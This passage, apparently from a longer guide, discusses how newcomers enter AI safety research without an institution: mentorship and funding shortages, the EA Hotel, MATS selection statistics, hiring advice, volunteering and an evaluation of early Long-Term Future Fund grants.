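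The shortage of mentors partly explains why someone so new to research was supervising four people. The field was tiny until recently, so few people have enough experience to supervise, and those who do usually have research of their own. Even at MATS, mentors in the summer 2026 cohort were to take on little more than one fellow each on average. According to a commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a smaller programme called FIG was fairly open to beginners in 2023 but accepted fewer than 2% of applicants by late 2025. The commenter thought fellowships were valuable mainly because they find people a mentor with less initiative on their part.

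Other commenters on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* disagreed about what limits the number of new researchers. One said there wasn't enough money, and that training people faster wouldn't help because there were few senior jobs for them. Another suspected that experienced mentors were scarcer than money, and that getting the right people onto the right projects was slower than funding them. A third agreed, thinking that large donors had made money plentiful, though well-directed money was still fairly scarce.

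Money and mentorship are both in short supply, and which shortage matters more depends on the person. Möhn had a team and a project waiting at AI Safety Camp but lacked about three months' living costs. About a dozen friends of the 2026 security paper's author took introductory courses from BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety online. Very few of them went on to publish peer-reviewed research. Many were rejected from competitive fellowships such as MATS and said they gave up because they lacked mentorship and guidance. A living stipend alone would probably not have solved their problem.

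Money can pay for some mentoring. An hour a week for six months is 26 hours, which would cost $5,200 at an invented rate of $200 an hour, or about 15% of Daniel's $35,000 grant in the example above. Finding a suitable researcher with that much time to spare would be harder. Tutors are easier to hire, but most can only teach what is already in textbooks.

### Asking strangers for feedback

Hobbhahn recommends writing two or three pages before starting a project, covering its goal, why reaching it would help, the concrete steps, and how the work relates to other people's. The researcher then sends a friendly message to people who have written about similar topics, and shares the document with anyone who agrees to look. Busy people won't give detailed comments, so he suggests asking someone more senior only whether the project is worthwhile and feasible for one person working alone. A researcher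 who asks too early will hear objections they could have thought of themselves, but one who waits too long may spend weeks on a plan that was never going to work.

The commenter who described FIG suggests that newcomers go beyond asking for feedback by picking a researcher whose work they admire, thinking of a specific way to speed that work up, and sending a proposal, ideally through a mutual contact. The commenter warns that most such messages will fail, but says a single good match can be enough. If, for example, each message had a one in ten chance of leading somewhere, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, after ten messages and about 88% after twenty. If each proposal took half a day to prepare, twenty would take two working weeks.

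The true rate could be much lower than one in ten, and nobody in the discussion gives a figure. Another commenter had been trying this approach for a few months and it seemed to be going well, but they wanted to see whether they could publish their current paper before judging it. The security paper's author recommends finding papers one likes and writing to their authors with a simple extension or comparison, and thinks less well-known academics are more likely to respond. They regret not doing this for their own paper.

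### Working with a collaborator

The security paper had two authors, both independent, and the workshop was part of ACNS 2026, an applied cryptography conference. The author admits that strategic mistakes took up some of the project's eight months. They had no mentor in AI security, though people in entirely different fields gave them some general guidance. The author concludes from this experience that explaining one's thinking to a committed collaborator provides about 80% of the "calibration" a mentor would normally give. "Calibration" here seems to mean an accurate sense of whether one's ideas and work are any good.

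The figure is an impression, and the author had no mentored project to compare it with. The only measurements available are two predictions. The author gave the economics paper a 65% chance of acceptance, and it was rejected, then gave the security paper 30%, and it was accepted. The author regards both estimates as clearly wrong, but even if they had been sound, both surprises would happen about one time in ten (0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105). Two predictions are too few to show much, and they don't show that having a collaborator improved the author's judgement of the second paper.

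A collaborator's value also depends on which mistakes they catch. Suppose a beginner makes ten mistakes during a project. Eight are gaps in reasoning that any attentive listener would notice, and each would waste a day. The other two come from not knowing the field, such as repeating a published experiment, and each would waste 20 working days. A collaborator who is also a beginner might catch the first eight, which is 80% of the mistakes, and save 8 of the 48 days, or about 17%. Somebody who knows the literature could save most of the other 40 with one email. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this the author's claim could be true and a mentor could still help much more than a collaborator.

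A collaborator is much easier to find than a mentor and can help just as much in some ways. For example, two people who have promised each other a draft are more likely to write it. The author says that collaborators needn't be especially technical, as long as they care about the project, and advises people not to worry about sharing credit. Hobbhahn suggests looking on forums and at conferences, and counts anything from a short monthly call to daily work together as collaboration. He warns that most people don't announce what they are working on, so researchers should expect to have to seek out collaborators themselves.

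Some research partnerships work badly. The software engineer who studied on an LTFF grant worked twice with someone more skilled at research, first in a two-week sprint that failed and later on a project with Joseph Bloom. In the project with Bloom, but not in the sprint, the engineer had a task that the partner needed done.

### Public deadlines

Hobbhahn prefers to commit at the start to ending the project with a post that answers its question, even if the answer is that he tried several things and none worked. He finds this commitment helps him make progress. Other people prefer open-ended exploration, but that makes it harder to notice when a project has stalled. He also suggests setting intermediate goals, or writing down in advance how to tell whether the research succeeded.

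The former MIRI researcher's end-of-September deadline was only a private promise. Nobody was waiting for the answer, and the researcher hadn't decided what to do if there wasn't one. A deadline would probably work better if someone else knew the date and the researcher had chosen a fallback in advance, such as applying for courses. Deadlines can also do harm, as when the fixed end of a grant forces people on the default path to write up an unfinished project.

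### The EA Hotel

Some people move to find company. The best-known place to do so cheaply is the EA Hotel in the English seaside town of Blackpool, which opened in 2018 and is now officially the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research, or CEEALAR. According to CEEALAR, people working to reduce the largest risks to humanity pay between nothing and £900 a month for a room, a workspace and vegan food, and live with 15 to 20 others. A year at the top rate would cost £10,800, well below Ruth's £18,000 grant. A first stay lasts up to six weeks, and residents can then ask to extend it by up to three months at a time, up to a year in total. The staff consider their progress each time, which gives residents regular deadlines as well as company.

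Most of the evidence that staying at the CEEALAR hotel helps comes from the hotel and its supporters. In a November 2025 funding appeal, CEEALAR claimed that people were 106% more productive than they would have been otherwise. Nobody can observe what the same people would have done elsewhere, so the figure has to rest on an estimate. In the discussion below the appeal, the hotel acknowledged that some residents "drift without making progress" when they have too little structure, and it planned to add regular check-ins and access to mentors.

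Visitors have also left comments under Colbourn's *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*, a copy of the appeal on the donation site Manifund. Camille Berger, who stayed for a month, reported being more focused there than for a long time, and credited the silent workspace and motivated colleagues. In an older comment, a staff member estimated that of about 200 past guests, at least half were still working on causes that effective altruists favour, and about ten were in high-impact jobs, for example as an engineer at DeepMind. He apologised for the lack of firm data and said that burnout had been a problem mainly among the staff.

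The hotel's finances have been precarious for most of its existence. By October 2019 the EA Hotel, which cost about £5,700 a month to run, had run out of money. CEEALAR told its supporters that in late 2023 it had less than four months' money left, after its largest donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, declined to support it again. The accounts below come from the Charity Commission's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* page, except for the last year's, which come from Open Charities' *Centre For Enabling Ea Learning & Research*.

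| Year to 31 October | Income | Spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £214,220 | £211,630 | +£2,590 |
| 2022 | £154,650 | £132,760 | +£21,890 |
| 2023 | £184,510 | £196,160 | −£11,650 |
| 2024 | £284,498 | £165,577 | +£118,921 |

The 2024 surplus would have covered almost nine months at that year's rate of spending, but by November 2025 the hotel was again down to about four months' money. It also urgently needed £30,000 because the roof of its nineteenth-century building was at risk of collapse. In its appeal, the hotel gave a full budget of £270,000 and a funding gap of £330,000 for 2026. The gap is larger than the budget, so it must include something else, perhaps the 18 months of reserves the hotel hoped to build.

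Costs have risen too. The hotel spent £625 a month per resident in 2023, according to CEEALAR's *How The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research would use additional funding*. The 2026 budget works out at £1,125 a month for each of 20 residents, although it also covers a new fellowship and other events.

The hotel seems to have survived the winter, since the volunteers who run AISafety.com, a directory of resources for newcomers, arranged to hold a four-day event there in September 2026. That doesn't show how secure the hotel is, so anyone planning to give up a flat and move to Blackpool should ask how many months of funding it has left.

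### Group programmes

Hobbhahn thinks joining a group programme is almost certainly better than working alone if its subject fits, and recommends applying even if the chance of getting in is low. Such programmes supply peers, a timetable and sometimes a mentor. One edition of AI Safety Camp had 130 participants in 26 projects, an average of five per project. Its organisers were living on savings at the time and warned that the camp would probably end without donations. An evaluation they commissioned gave a preliminary estimate that the camp produced one new safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 it received. The organisers published this estimate in an appeal for money, and the true figure depends heavily on how many of those people would have become researchers anyway.

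*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes how hard it is to create such a programme from nothing. Participants were meant to spend up to five weeks on what its organiser considered the hard part of alignment. The programme attracted 298 applicants, about half with doctorates, but it started two weeks late and in some disorder, and only about 15 people, or 5% of applicants, took part.

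The organiser had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and expected to share the work with more technical colleagues. But a reviewer needed to understand alignment research, write clearly, and have several free hours every day, and nobody else on the team met all three conditions. At 20 minutes each, 298 replies would take about 100 hours. A colleague built software to rank the applicants by comparing them in pairs, but fixing it took several days, and reading the applications by hand proved faster. The team also had to write study guides for each subject, which required far more reading and mathematics than anyone had expected.

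For next time, the organiser plans to promise feedback to only 50 people, allow at least three months for preparation, and begin with a reading list. A commenter thought the programme should have started on time, with feedback to rejected applicants sent a month after it ended or not at all. That would probably have been better for the participants, but the rejected applicants, many of whom were presumably also working without a mentor, would have had to wait for feedback or go without it.

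## From independent work to a job, a fellowship or a new organisation

In her seventh month, Ruth, the invented programmer from Leeds, applies for a fellowship, two jobs and a second grant. Most of the people who read her applications have never worked with her. They have to judge her from a CV, a few links and perhaps a few hours of her time, and they usually have plenty of other capable applicants.

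In late summer 2022, while doing a doctorate in machine learning, Hobbhahn applied for several full-time jobs in AI safety. People kept saying that the field needed more researchers, so he expected to find a place easily. He reached the last stage of several hiring processes but got no offer. By the following year he had started Apollo Research, was running its hiring, and had conducted between 70 and 100 interviews. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), he writes that he thinks every organisation that turned him down made the right choice.

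### What independent work shows an employer

Hobbhahn compares two imaginary candidates for an interpretability job. Both have a decent background in machine learning and care about the organisation's mission. Candidate A has interesting ideas for projects. Candidate B also has good ideas, and has spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code. An employer can judge B's technical skill from the code. B also finished the project and wrote it up, which is evidence of persistence, and then applied for more work of the same kind, so B probably enjoyed it. B may well get the job because of those three months, even though both candidates have about five years of similar education.

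Employers learn less about how an independent researcher works with other people. Ruth's project doesn't show whether she could take over a colleague's half-finished experiment, or work hard on a problem that her manager chose and she finds dull. It also gives little evidence of whether she can work in a large, shared codebase. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Nanda said that the companies building the most advanced AI models care most about research ability and engineering skill. By engineering he mainly meant finding one's way around code that hundreds of people have worked on and nobody can hold in their head. This is hard to learn outside a large technology company. Small, improvised programs are often enough for independent research, and a fantastic researcher can get hired without experience of large codebases, but that experience is still valuable.

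Nanda was more encouraging about degrees. He called a paper "kind of a portable credential", because people who recognise good work don't mind whether the author wrote it at a famous university or alone. But he admitted that busy people decide what to read partly by where the author studied. Research on current language models also gets more attention than research on other systems. Nanda himself persuaded Josh Engels to leave a doctorate in interpretability a few years early and join his team at Google DeepMind. Engels had already done excellent research, though at a university.

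Different jobs also call for different evidence. When MATS (2026) analysed its own admissions, it found that interpretability mentors put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skill, whereas mentors working on controlling or overseeing AI systems valued software engineering and soft skills. Ben West, who was hiring for non-research jobs in 2026, was sceptical of the common advice to write in public. He thought applicants should instead show that they are already good at the job they want, which a blog post can't do for most jobs. Writing posts and papers is part of a researcher's job, so for researchers the two pieces of advice mostly agree.

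### CV screens

Hobbhahn originally told readers that a rejection without an interview probably meant they needed about six more months of practice. Nanda objected in a comment that he had screened a lot of CVs and found the process very noisy, because it favours people with obvious credentials and people who know how to lay out a CV. Six months of study may not produce anything that shows up on a CV. Nanda suggested that people who keep failing at this stage ask a friend with hiring experience to read their application. Hobbhahn added a note to his advice.

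In the largest fellowship, a language model now does much of the first reading. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS used one to remove applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard and then to grade the rest. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* includes the formula for applicants to experimental research:

score = 0.50*R* + 0.35*T* + 0.15*S*

*R* is research skill, *S* is soft skills, and *T* is technical ability (50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics). MATS multiplies *R* by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to their chosen mentors, by 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area, and by 0.60 if it is distant.

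Suppose the grader marks everything out of five. Ruth gets 3 for research, all of it directly relevant, and 3 for soft skills. Her marks for machine learning, software and mathematics are 2, 4 and 2, so *T* is 2.6 and her score is 1.50 + 0.91 + 0.45 = 2.86. A physicist with a longer publication record gets 4 for research, but in a distant field, so *R* falls to 2.4. The physicist's technical marks are 2, 2 and 5, so *T* is again 2.6, and with the same soft skills the score is 1.20 + 0.91 + 0.45 = 2.56. Without the multiplier, the physicist would have scored 3.36 and beaten Ruth.

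A short project in the right area can therefore make up for a thin record, at least at this stage. The roughly 600 highest-scoring applicants could then apply to particular mentors. MATS also found that its process had in effect penalised applications that the AI-text detector Pangram flagged, although its policy on AI use had not been very explicit.

### Work tests, interviews and references

Nanda gives people who apply to work with him at MATS a ten-hour task. He finds the difference between judging them by the task and by a CV "like night and day", and he accepts many people who look mediocre on paper. Tasks like this suit independent researchers because an applicant's university doesn't affect the result. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a MATS stream called Megastream. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* describes its test, a five-hour take-home research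 engineering exercise.

Short coding tests look much less useful. In several MATS cohorts, a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the scores didn't predict how mentors rated fellows during the programme in three cohorts, with 275 rated fellows between them. Mentors only rated people who got in, and most of those had presumably done fairly well on the test, so it may still identify people who can't program. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. Even so, an applicant for autumn 2026 wrote in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* that they had about a week to take standardised tests, submit references and write essays.

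In a research interview, applicants talk about past projects and answer questions. Hobbhahn also prepared to explain what he wanted to work on next, because his plans had nothing to do with his doctorate. He has found expertise much harder to fake than he expected, since a good question quickly exposes the limits of what someone knows. He advises people to decide before an interview not to exaggerate, because they may be tempted to when they're nervous. Someone who did a project alone should be able to explain every decision in it, including the bad ones. If a collaborator or a language model did the difficult part, the interviewer will probably find out.

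In one of his final interviews, Hobbhahn couldn't answer detailed questions about the alignment problem. He knew straight afterwards that he had failed, but the questions led him to change his research agenda. He also learned from interviews what organisations were working on, which was usually three months or more ahead of anything they had published. Independent researchers seldom get such information any other way.

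References are harder for people who have had no supervisor in the field. MATS applicants can name up to two referees. MATS sorts referees into eight kinds, and of these, people at AI safety organisations were the strongest sign that a mentor would want the applicant. This may be partly because good applicants are more likely to know such people. Ruth can name the author who argued with her for a week about the failed replication, which would probably help her application more than a warm letter from her old manager.

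Nanda says he is more likely to answer an email from a stranger if he can reply within a minute, so the question should be short and easy to find. He wants senders to list their most impressive work near the top, because he has to decide quickly which emails to answer. He would rather they wrote to somebody who will have more time, such as the first author of a paper or a person who joined a team in the last six months, and who may be a good mentor.

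### How well selection works

Hobbhahn thinks hiring in the field is mostly fair. Whenever he felt an interview had gone badly, he was rejected. He often knew the person who got the job and could see why they were chosen. He therefore tells applicants to get better at the work itself and spend less time practising interview puzzles or building a network.

Selection seems to involve a good deal of chance, judging by figures from MATS. It is easy to find reasons why successful applicants deserved to be chosen, and employers rarely discover how the people they rejected would have done. In three MATS cohorts, everything the programme knew from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Those ratings are rough, since mentors tended to score a fellow similarly on everything, and they cover only the people who got in. MATS was much better at recognising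 weak applications, and mentors almost never wanted the lowest-scoring applicants in the last stage. Someone whose record is clearly too thin will probably fail everywhere, but a borderline applicant could succeed with one mentor and fail with another.

### The competition in numbers

MATS received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from between 878 and 1,454 for each of the previous four cohorts. It made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every 18 applicants. MATS tells applicants to expect an acceptance rate of 4% to 7%. In an earlier comment, Ryan Kidd of MATS put the rate at about 15%. He wrote that many of those MATS rejected were very capable researchers or engineers who couldn't find anything better, and that independent research was a worse option for them.

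| Opening | Applicants | Places | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,210 | about 120 offers | about 5% |
| AI safety job at a technology company, Hobbhahn's 2023 estimate | more than 100 | 1 | less than 1% |
| Software engineer at CEA, not an AI safety job | 85 | 1 | about 1% |

A good applicant's chance of getting a job is higher than the success rate at any one organisation suggests, because they can apply to several. Hobbhahn gave himself a chance of between 5% and 20% at each organisation on his list, and about 50% of getting at least one offer from the five or six he chose. That is roughly right if the decisions are independent. With a 12% chance at each of six organisations, the chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.88⁶, or about 54%. But his true chance was probably lower, because the organisations all look at the same CV and a weakness that puts off one will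 probably put off the others.

Hobbhahn's figure of more than 100 applicants isn't specific to junior jobs, and competition has probably grown since 2023, as it has at MATS. For the software job at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a sample of the actual work again screened out far more people than an interview did. CEA reported that 48 of the 85 applicants passed the first screening and 45 passed a short interview. Some then withdrew, and only eight of the 35 who did a trial task passed it.

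MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Of these, 15.2% had at least one mentor who wanted them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers, so returning applicants made up nearly half of everyone a mentor wanted. They may have improved in between, or just learned how to fill in the form. Those who came close the first time were probably also the most willing to reapply. The figures therefore don't show that a second attempt will more than double a newcomer's chances.

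### Going straight into a job

An independent researcher can move directly into a job. Byrnes, for example, worked on a grant and now has a research post at Astera. An engineer without an undergraduate degree has described studying machine learning research alone, publishing papers with little mentorship, and then joining OpenAI, but called the case quite unusual and warned against drawing general conclusions from it.

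Sometimes an employer approaches a researcher first. Several people and organisations have asked Hobbhahn to apply for a job or help with a project, and they nearly always mentioned one of his blog posts. None of this got him a job in 2022, but people thought of him when they had an opening.

Before applying that year, he spent at most 20 hours on a planning document. In it he listed his strengths and weaknesses, the arguments for and against each organisation, and a "default path" of independent research and further study in case they all rejected him. He then crossed out every organisation he liked less than the default path, and realised he had wanted to apply to some of them mainly for status. Friends who read the document pointed out strengths he hadn't noticed, and having an acceptable fallback made him much less anxious. Someone already working independently could use the same comparison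 to see which jobs are worth giving up their own research for.

### Going through a fellowship

The software engineer who studied for five months on an LTFF grant went to MATS next, then worked on another grant-funded project, and got a government job offer around the end of 2023. Hobbhahn had also done independent research before MATS and still benefited a lot from the programme.

By July 2025, Nanda had supervised about 50 junior researchers over four years. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, counted seven of them (14%) at major AI companies. Several others had important jobs in government or at regulators. The seven don't include people at smaller safety organisations or universities, and some of the 50 were still in training, since Nanda had about 16 fellows at the time.

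The 14% figure is for people with a well-known mentor. Nanda mentors mainly through MATS, where he chooses people partly by their ten-hour task. He then puts them in pairs and spends an hour and a half a week with each pair, mostly helping them decide what to do next. His fellows also have a reference from someone who runs a team at Google DeepMind. Ruth has none of these advantages, so she can infer almost nothing from the figure about her chances of joining such a company if she keeps working alone.

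### How grants and fellowships feed each other

The main MATS programme lasted ten weeks, and many fellows were only beginning to make progress when it ended. MATS ran a four-month extension from April to July 2024 so that they could finish. To get a place, fellows needed their mentor's support, a research plan that convinced reviewers, and outside funding, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. Fifty people applied and 36 got in.

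Grant-makers therefore in effect helped decide whom MATS admitted. A mentor's support and a place at MATS probably also made it easier to persuade a grant-maker, though how much easier is unknown. Around three quarters of the fellows published some kind of result from the extension. When MATS contacted them about five months later, a third of the 18 who replied were doing independent research, which usually needs another grant. In the report on the winter 2023–24 programme, which ended just before this extension, fellows named a publication record and funding as their biggest remaining obstacles. The extension helped them build a publication record, but they needed funding before they could join.

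By January 2026, MATS was funding extensions of six to 12 months itself, and about three quarters of fellows were continuing into one. Losing the LTFF therefore no longer threatens the second half of a MATS fellowship, but people who are still trying to get in have gained less. A publication record has been the most consistent sign in their applications of who will do well, and someone without a university or an employer may need a grant to have time to build that record.

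### Helping a project unpaid

Some people begin by volunteering. In a footnote to *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a LessWrong user called plex describes handing over Alignment Ecosystem Development, the organisation behind the AISafety.com directory for newcomers, to Bryce Robertson because he had been a competent volunteer there for a while. In plex's opinion, Robertson has since improved the organisation much more than plex would have.

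An employer learns a lot about a volunteer, who works with its people on its problems for weeks or months, whereas a hiring process offers perhaps ten hours. But plex doesn't say how long Robertson had volunteered or whether the new role came with a salary. People who take on more responsibility don't always get paid for it. When plex wrote this in late 2025, they had worked full-time on AI risk for five years without a salary and had used up most of their savings.

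Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, volunteered for the same directory. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes treating her paid work as a side project for about six months. She interviewed users of AISafety.com and redesigned its events page. She also rebuilt another organisation's website, took courses, and went to a conference, where people told her that the field needed her skills. By June she had some promising leads but no confirmed paid work in AI safety.

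Marais had heard rumours of exploitation and could see how it might happen, because people are worried about AI, they need to do free work to get paid work, and others expect them to make sacrifices for the cause. A commenter pointed out that if demand for non-researchers were as high as people claim, nobody would need to work unpaid for months to get a job. Another had watched skilled professionals spend months learning and volunteering, then leave for other sectors, and wondered whether the field was selecting people who could get through a long period of uncertainty over people who could contribute most.

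One reader suggested that organisations pay for small, separate pieces of work, such as a communications plan or a review of their hiring process. The organisation would get something useful, and both sides would find out whether they wanted to continue. Marais, who was used to freelance contracts, liked the idea. It could work for research too. A small organisation could pay Ruth for three weeks to replicate a result it relies on, and would learn much more about her than it could from an interview.

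### Starting an organisation

After the rejections of 2022, Hobbhahn still had his default path, which was to do the work he cared about most with or without an employer, on a grant or his own savings if necessary. That work was using experiments to detect deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. Nobody was working on exactly the approach he found most important, so he started Apollo Research. By 2023 it was receiving many strong applications, some presumably from people in the position he had been in a year earlier.

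He attended MATS between working alone and running an organisation, and has said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The quotation comes from MATS's own advertising, but it fits his advice to do projects with a mentor or collaborators where possible.

About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation or research team. For autumn 2026, MATS added a track for people who want to start something new.

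Founding an organisation avoids the shortage of jobs and creates a few for other people. But it requires more money than one person's living costs, and the founder has to hire and manage staff, which independent researchers get little chance to practise. MATS had already selected and trained the fellows in its winter 2023–24 programme, but mentors thought that only 16% of those they assessed could start an organisation, compared with 41% who could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year.

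### Whether to apply or simply start

*Stop Applying And Get To Work*, published in November 2025, argues against spending most of one's time on applications. Its author, Pauliina, began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. The number of applicants kept growing, and beginners had almost no chance at supposedly entry-level positions. Pauliina came to think that constant applying teaches people to look competent rather than become competent. This matters most to people who expect very powerful AI soon, because they think they have little time to prepare.

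Pauliina recommends choosing a risk and one to three promising ways to reduce it, finding out who already works on them, and offering those people specific help that a busy person can accept without much thought. An organisation that has seen a volunteer do good work may hire them without a recruitment process. In the footnote about Robertson, plex agrees, and would rather take on someone who spent a few months trying to build useful things, even if the projects failed, than someone who spent those months on applications.

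The advice is explicitly for people who can motivate themselves and have enough money. Several replies discussed people outside that group. One commenter had seen people pressured to leave jobs or degrees, and made to feel uncommitted if they refused, even though leaving would have put their families in financial trouble. Another recommended that anyone with dependants or no safety net concentrate on earning money, then either fund their own work from savings or donate to support someone else's. A third added that living without a salary makes it harder for people who hope to have children later to find a partner.

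Commenters also thought people underestimate how much money they need. One suggested having enough savings to last at least six months longer than planned, and preferably a year longer, to avoid ever starting to feel poor. The same commenter advised against independent work as a first job, because people straight out of university usually benefit from at least six months with a boss.

Unpaid work caused the sharpest disagreement. When someone proposed that rejection letters link to the post, another commenter thought applicants would read this as "we're not going to fund you; you should totally do it for free instead", which seemed insulting or perhaps exploitative. One defender replied that volunteers in this field are producing a public good that they want themselves, and that nobody profits from them. That is a fair answer for a volunteer who fixes a public directory, but it is less convincing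 when an organisation could pay for the work and doesn't because enough people will do it for free.

Another objection was that some jobs can't be started without permission. Lobbying and policy work require contacts and credentials, and someone who doesn't know what they are doing can cause harm. Pauliina replied that the first steps can be small and safe, such as offering to correct mistakes on an organisation's website. A supporter pointed out that Pauliina had entered a form of policy advocacy this way. The objection still applies to more senior work, such as briefing a minister, because correcting a website doesn't qualify anyone to do it. Technical research is more open, because a newcomer can run an experiment on a public model without risk to anyone, and other people can check the result.

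Unsuccessful applications can still be useful. One commenter became a better writer through work tests for training programmes, and got helpful feedback and a clearer idea of what different organisations do. But these benefits mostly go to people who pass the first round. A training programme that rejected another commenter advised them to add AI safety projects to their public code, which they couldn't do without the skills the programme taught. Pauliina wanted organisations to publish how many people apply, and to begin with a form that takes less than 15 minutes, with no CV.

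Pauliina and Hobbhahn disagree less than the title of the post suggests. Hobbhahn also tells people to start a project in any area that interests them without asking permission, and Pauliina wouldn't discourage anyone with a good chance of getting in from applying. The first form for MATS takes an hour or two, which is little time to spend even for a 5% chance of success. Tailoring dozens of applications over seven months takes far longer and produces nothing that the next employer can read. One commenter who needed a salary suggested spending perhaps 80% of the available time on projects and 20% on applications, but called the numbers random. That commenter had organised mentoring programmes and led an AI Safety Camp project part-time. Others thought most people could find four to eight hours a week alongside a job. Candidate B's three-month project, about 500 hours of full-time work, would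 take more than a year and a half at six hours a week.

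## How often the route succeeds

Nobody seems to have counted how many people start on the independent route and where they end up. Someone who studies alone on savings and gives up after a year usually leaves no record. The published figures cover people who won a grant or a place in a programme. Most applicants are rejected, so a newcomer's chances are probably lower than those figures suggest.

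### What counts as success

Whether the route works for Ruth, the invented programmer from Leeds, depends on what counts as success, which could be useful research, a job, staying in the field or gaining skills. In her ten months she might publish a result that other researchers use, then go back to ordinary programming because nobody hires her. She might publish nothing of note but get a job at a safety organisation because she writes good code. Or she might live on one small grant after another for three years.

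Funders mostly want useful research, but that is the hardest kind of success to measure because informed people disagree about which research is useful. Habryka and the researchers he consulted, for example, disagreed about Alex Turner's early work. A job is easy to verify, and it means an employer chose the person over other candidates. But the number of jobs limits how many people can succeed this way, however good they are. Staying in the field is also easy to verify, but it puts someone on their last few months of savings in the same category as someone with a salary. Skills remain useful after a person leaves the field, but often only that person can say what they learned.

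These measures can give different results for the same people. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 72 replied. Their success rate is 49% if success means working or interning in AI alignment or control, 78% if it also includes doing alignment research independently, and 68% if it means having published alignment research. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, so the last measure sets a lower bar than peer review.

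Some outcomes are successes by one measure and failures by another. Three alumni of those programmes told MATS that they were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. They had jobs and presumably useful skills, but a donor who paid for safety research might think the money had done harm.

### Sempere's review of early grants

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) is the most direct evidence on what happened to people and projects that received small grants. It covers the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each one and judged the result against what he would have expected. He mostly worked alone and didn't contact many grantees, to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time.

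He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest. The other 23 totaled $803,650. The averages in the last column are calculated from his totals.

| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,800 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,500 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
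| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. Sempere found very little information about six of the others, and leaving those out raises the rate to 11 of 17, or 65%. The true rate for all 23 is between 48%, if none of the six went well, and 74%, if all of them did. Weighted by grant size, the range is wider, from 41% to 76%, because those six grants were larger on average.

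Sempere at first took a lack of information about a grant as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to judge. Successful projects are still more likely to leave traces. If 90% of the successful grants left enough for him to find, the 11 he counted would imply about 12 in all (11/0.9 = 12.2), and the overall success rate would be 53%.

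Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate", which he found intuitively disappointing. The rate in his table is 48% by number of grants, and he didn't explain the difference. He may have been thinking of the share of money that went to grants that met or beat expectations, which was 41%. He may instead have included the five grants he left out, which would make the rate 11 out of 28, or 39%. Or he may have had a stricter idea of success in mind.

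The categories also depend on what he expected of each project. He might have rated a very speculative project with a modest result above one that had a strong team and a clear plan and produced more. Judging one of the 17 grants differently would change the rate by six percentage points.

A more serious problem is that only about six grants in the two rounds supported individuals doing independent research or self-study. The rest went to organisations, events, forecasting projects and other work. Sempere didn't publish results by type of grant, so the rate among the independent researchers could be much higher or lower than the overall 48%.

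Neither of the two evaluations Sempere published in full concerns alignment research. In the first, Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views when he got the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value probably depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society in some other way, which is hard to measure. In the second, Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. Matyuhin said the money kept the centre open until 2020, after which it supported itself. Sempere rated that grant as successful as expected.

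He kept his notes on the other grantees private, though he showed them to some of the fund's managers. He thought most grantees had taken a reasonable risk, and that a public verdict could hurt people whose projects had failed, especially if the verdict was wrong. This seems fair to the grantees, but it means outsiders can't check his judgements or pick out the independent researchers among the grantees.

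Sempere also noticed that grantees who already had experience in the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. He described a pattern of people pursuing something unpaid, showing that they can do it, and later getting paid for it, which fits how Byrnes and several others got started. But Sempere gave no figures, and his method could have exaggerated the difference because people with a track record may have been easier to find online.

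Commenters told Sempere that the LTFF of 2018 was already quite different from that of 2021, and he was unsure how far his results applied to later grants. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had done a similar review.

### Later evidence from funders

The LTFF made far more grants in the following years but published less about each one. According to its report on the EA Forum, it paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million from January 2022 to April 2023. Sempere's search would also be harder to repeat for this period because 52 grantees asked the fund not to report on them publicly. If each had one grant, about one in six grants is missing from the public record.

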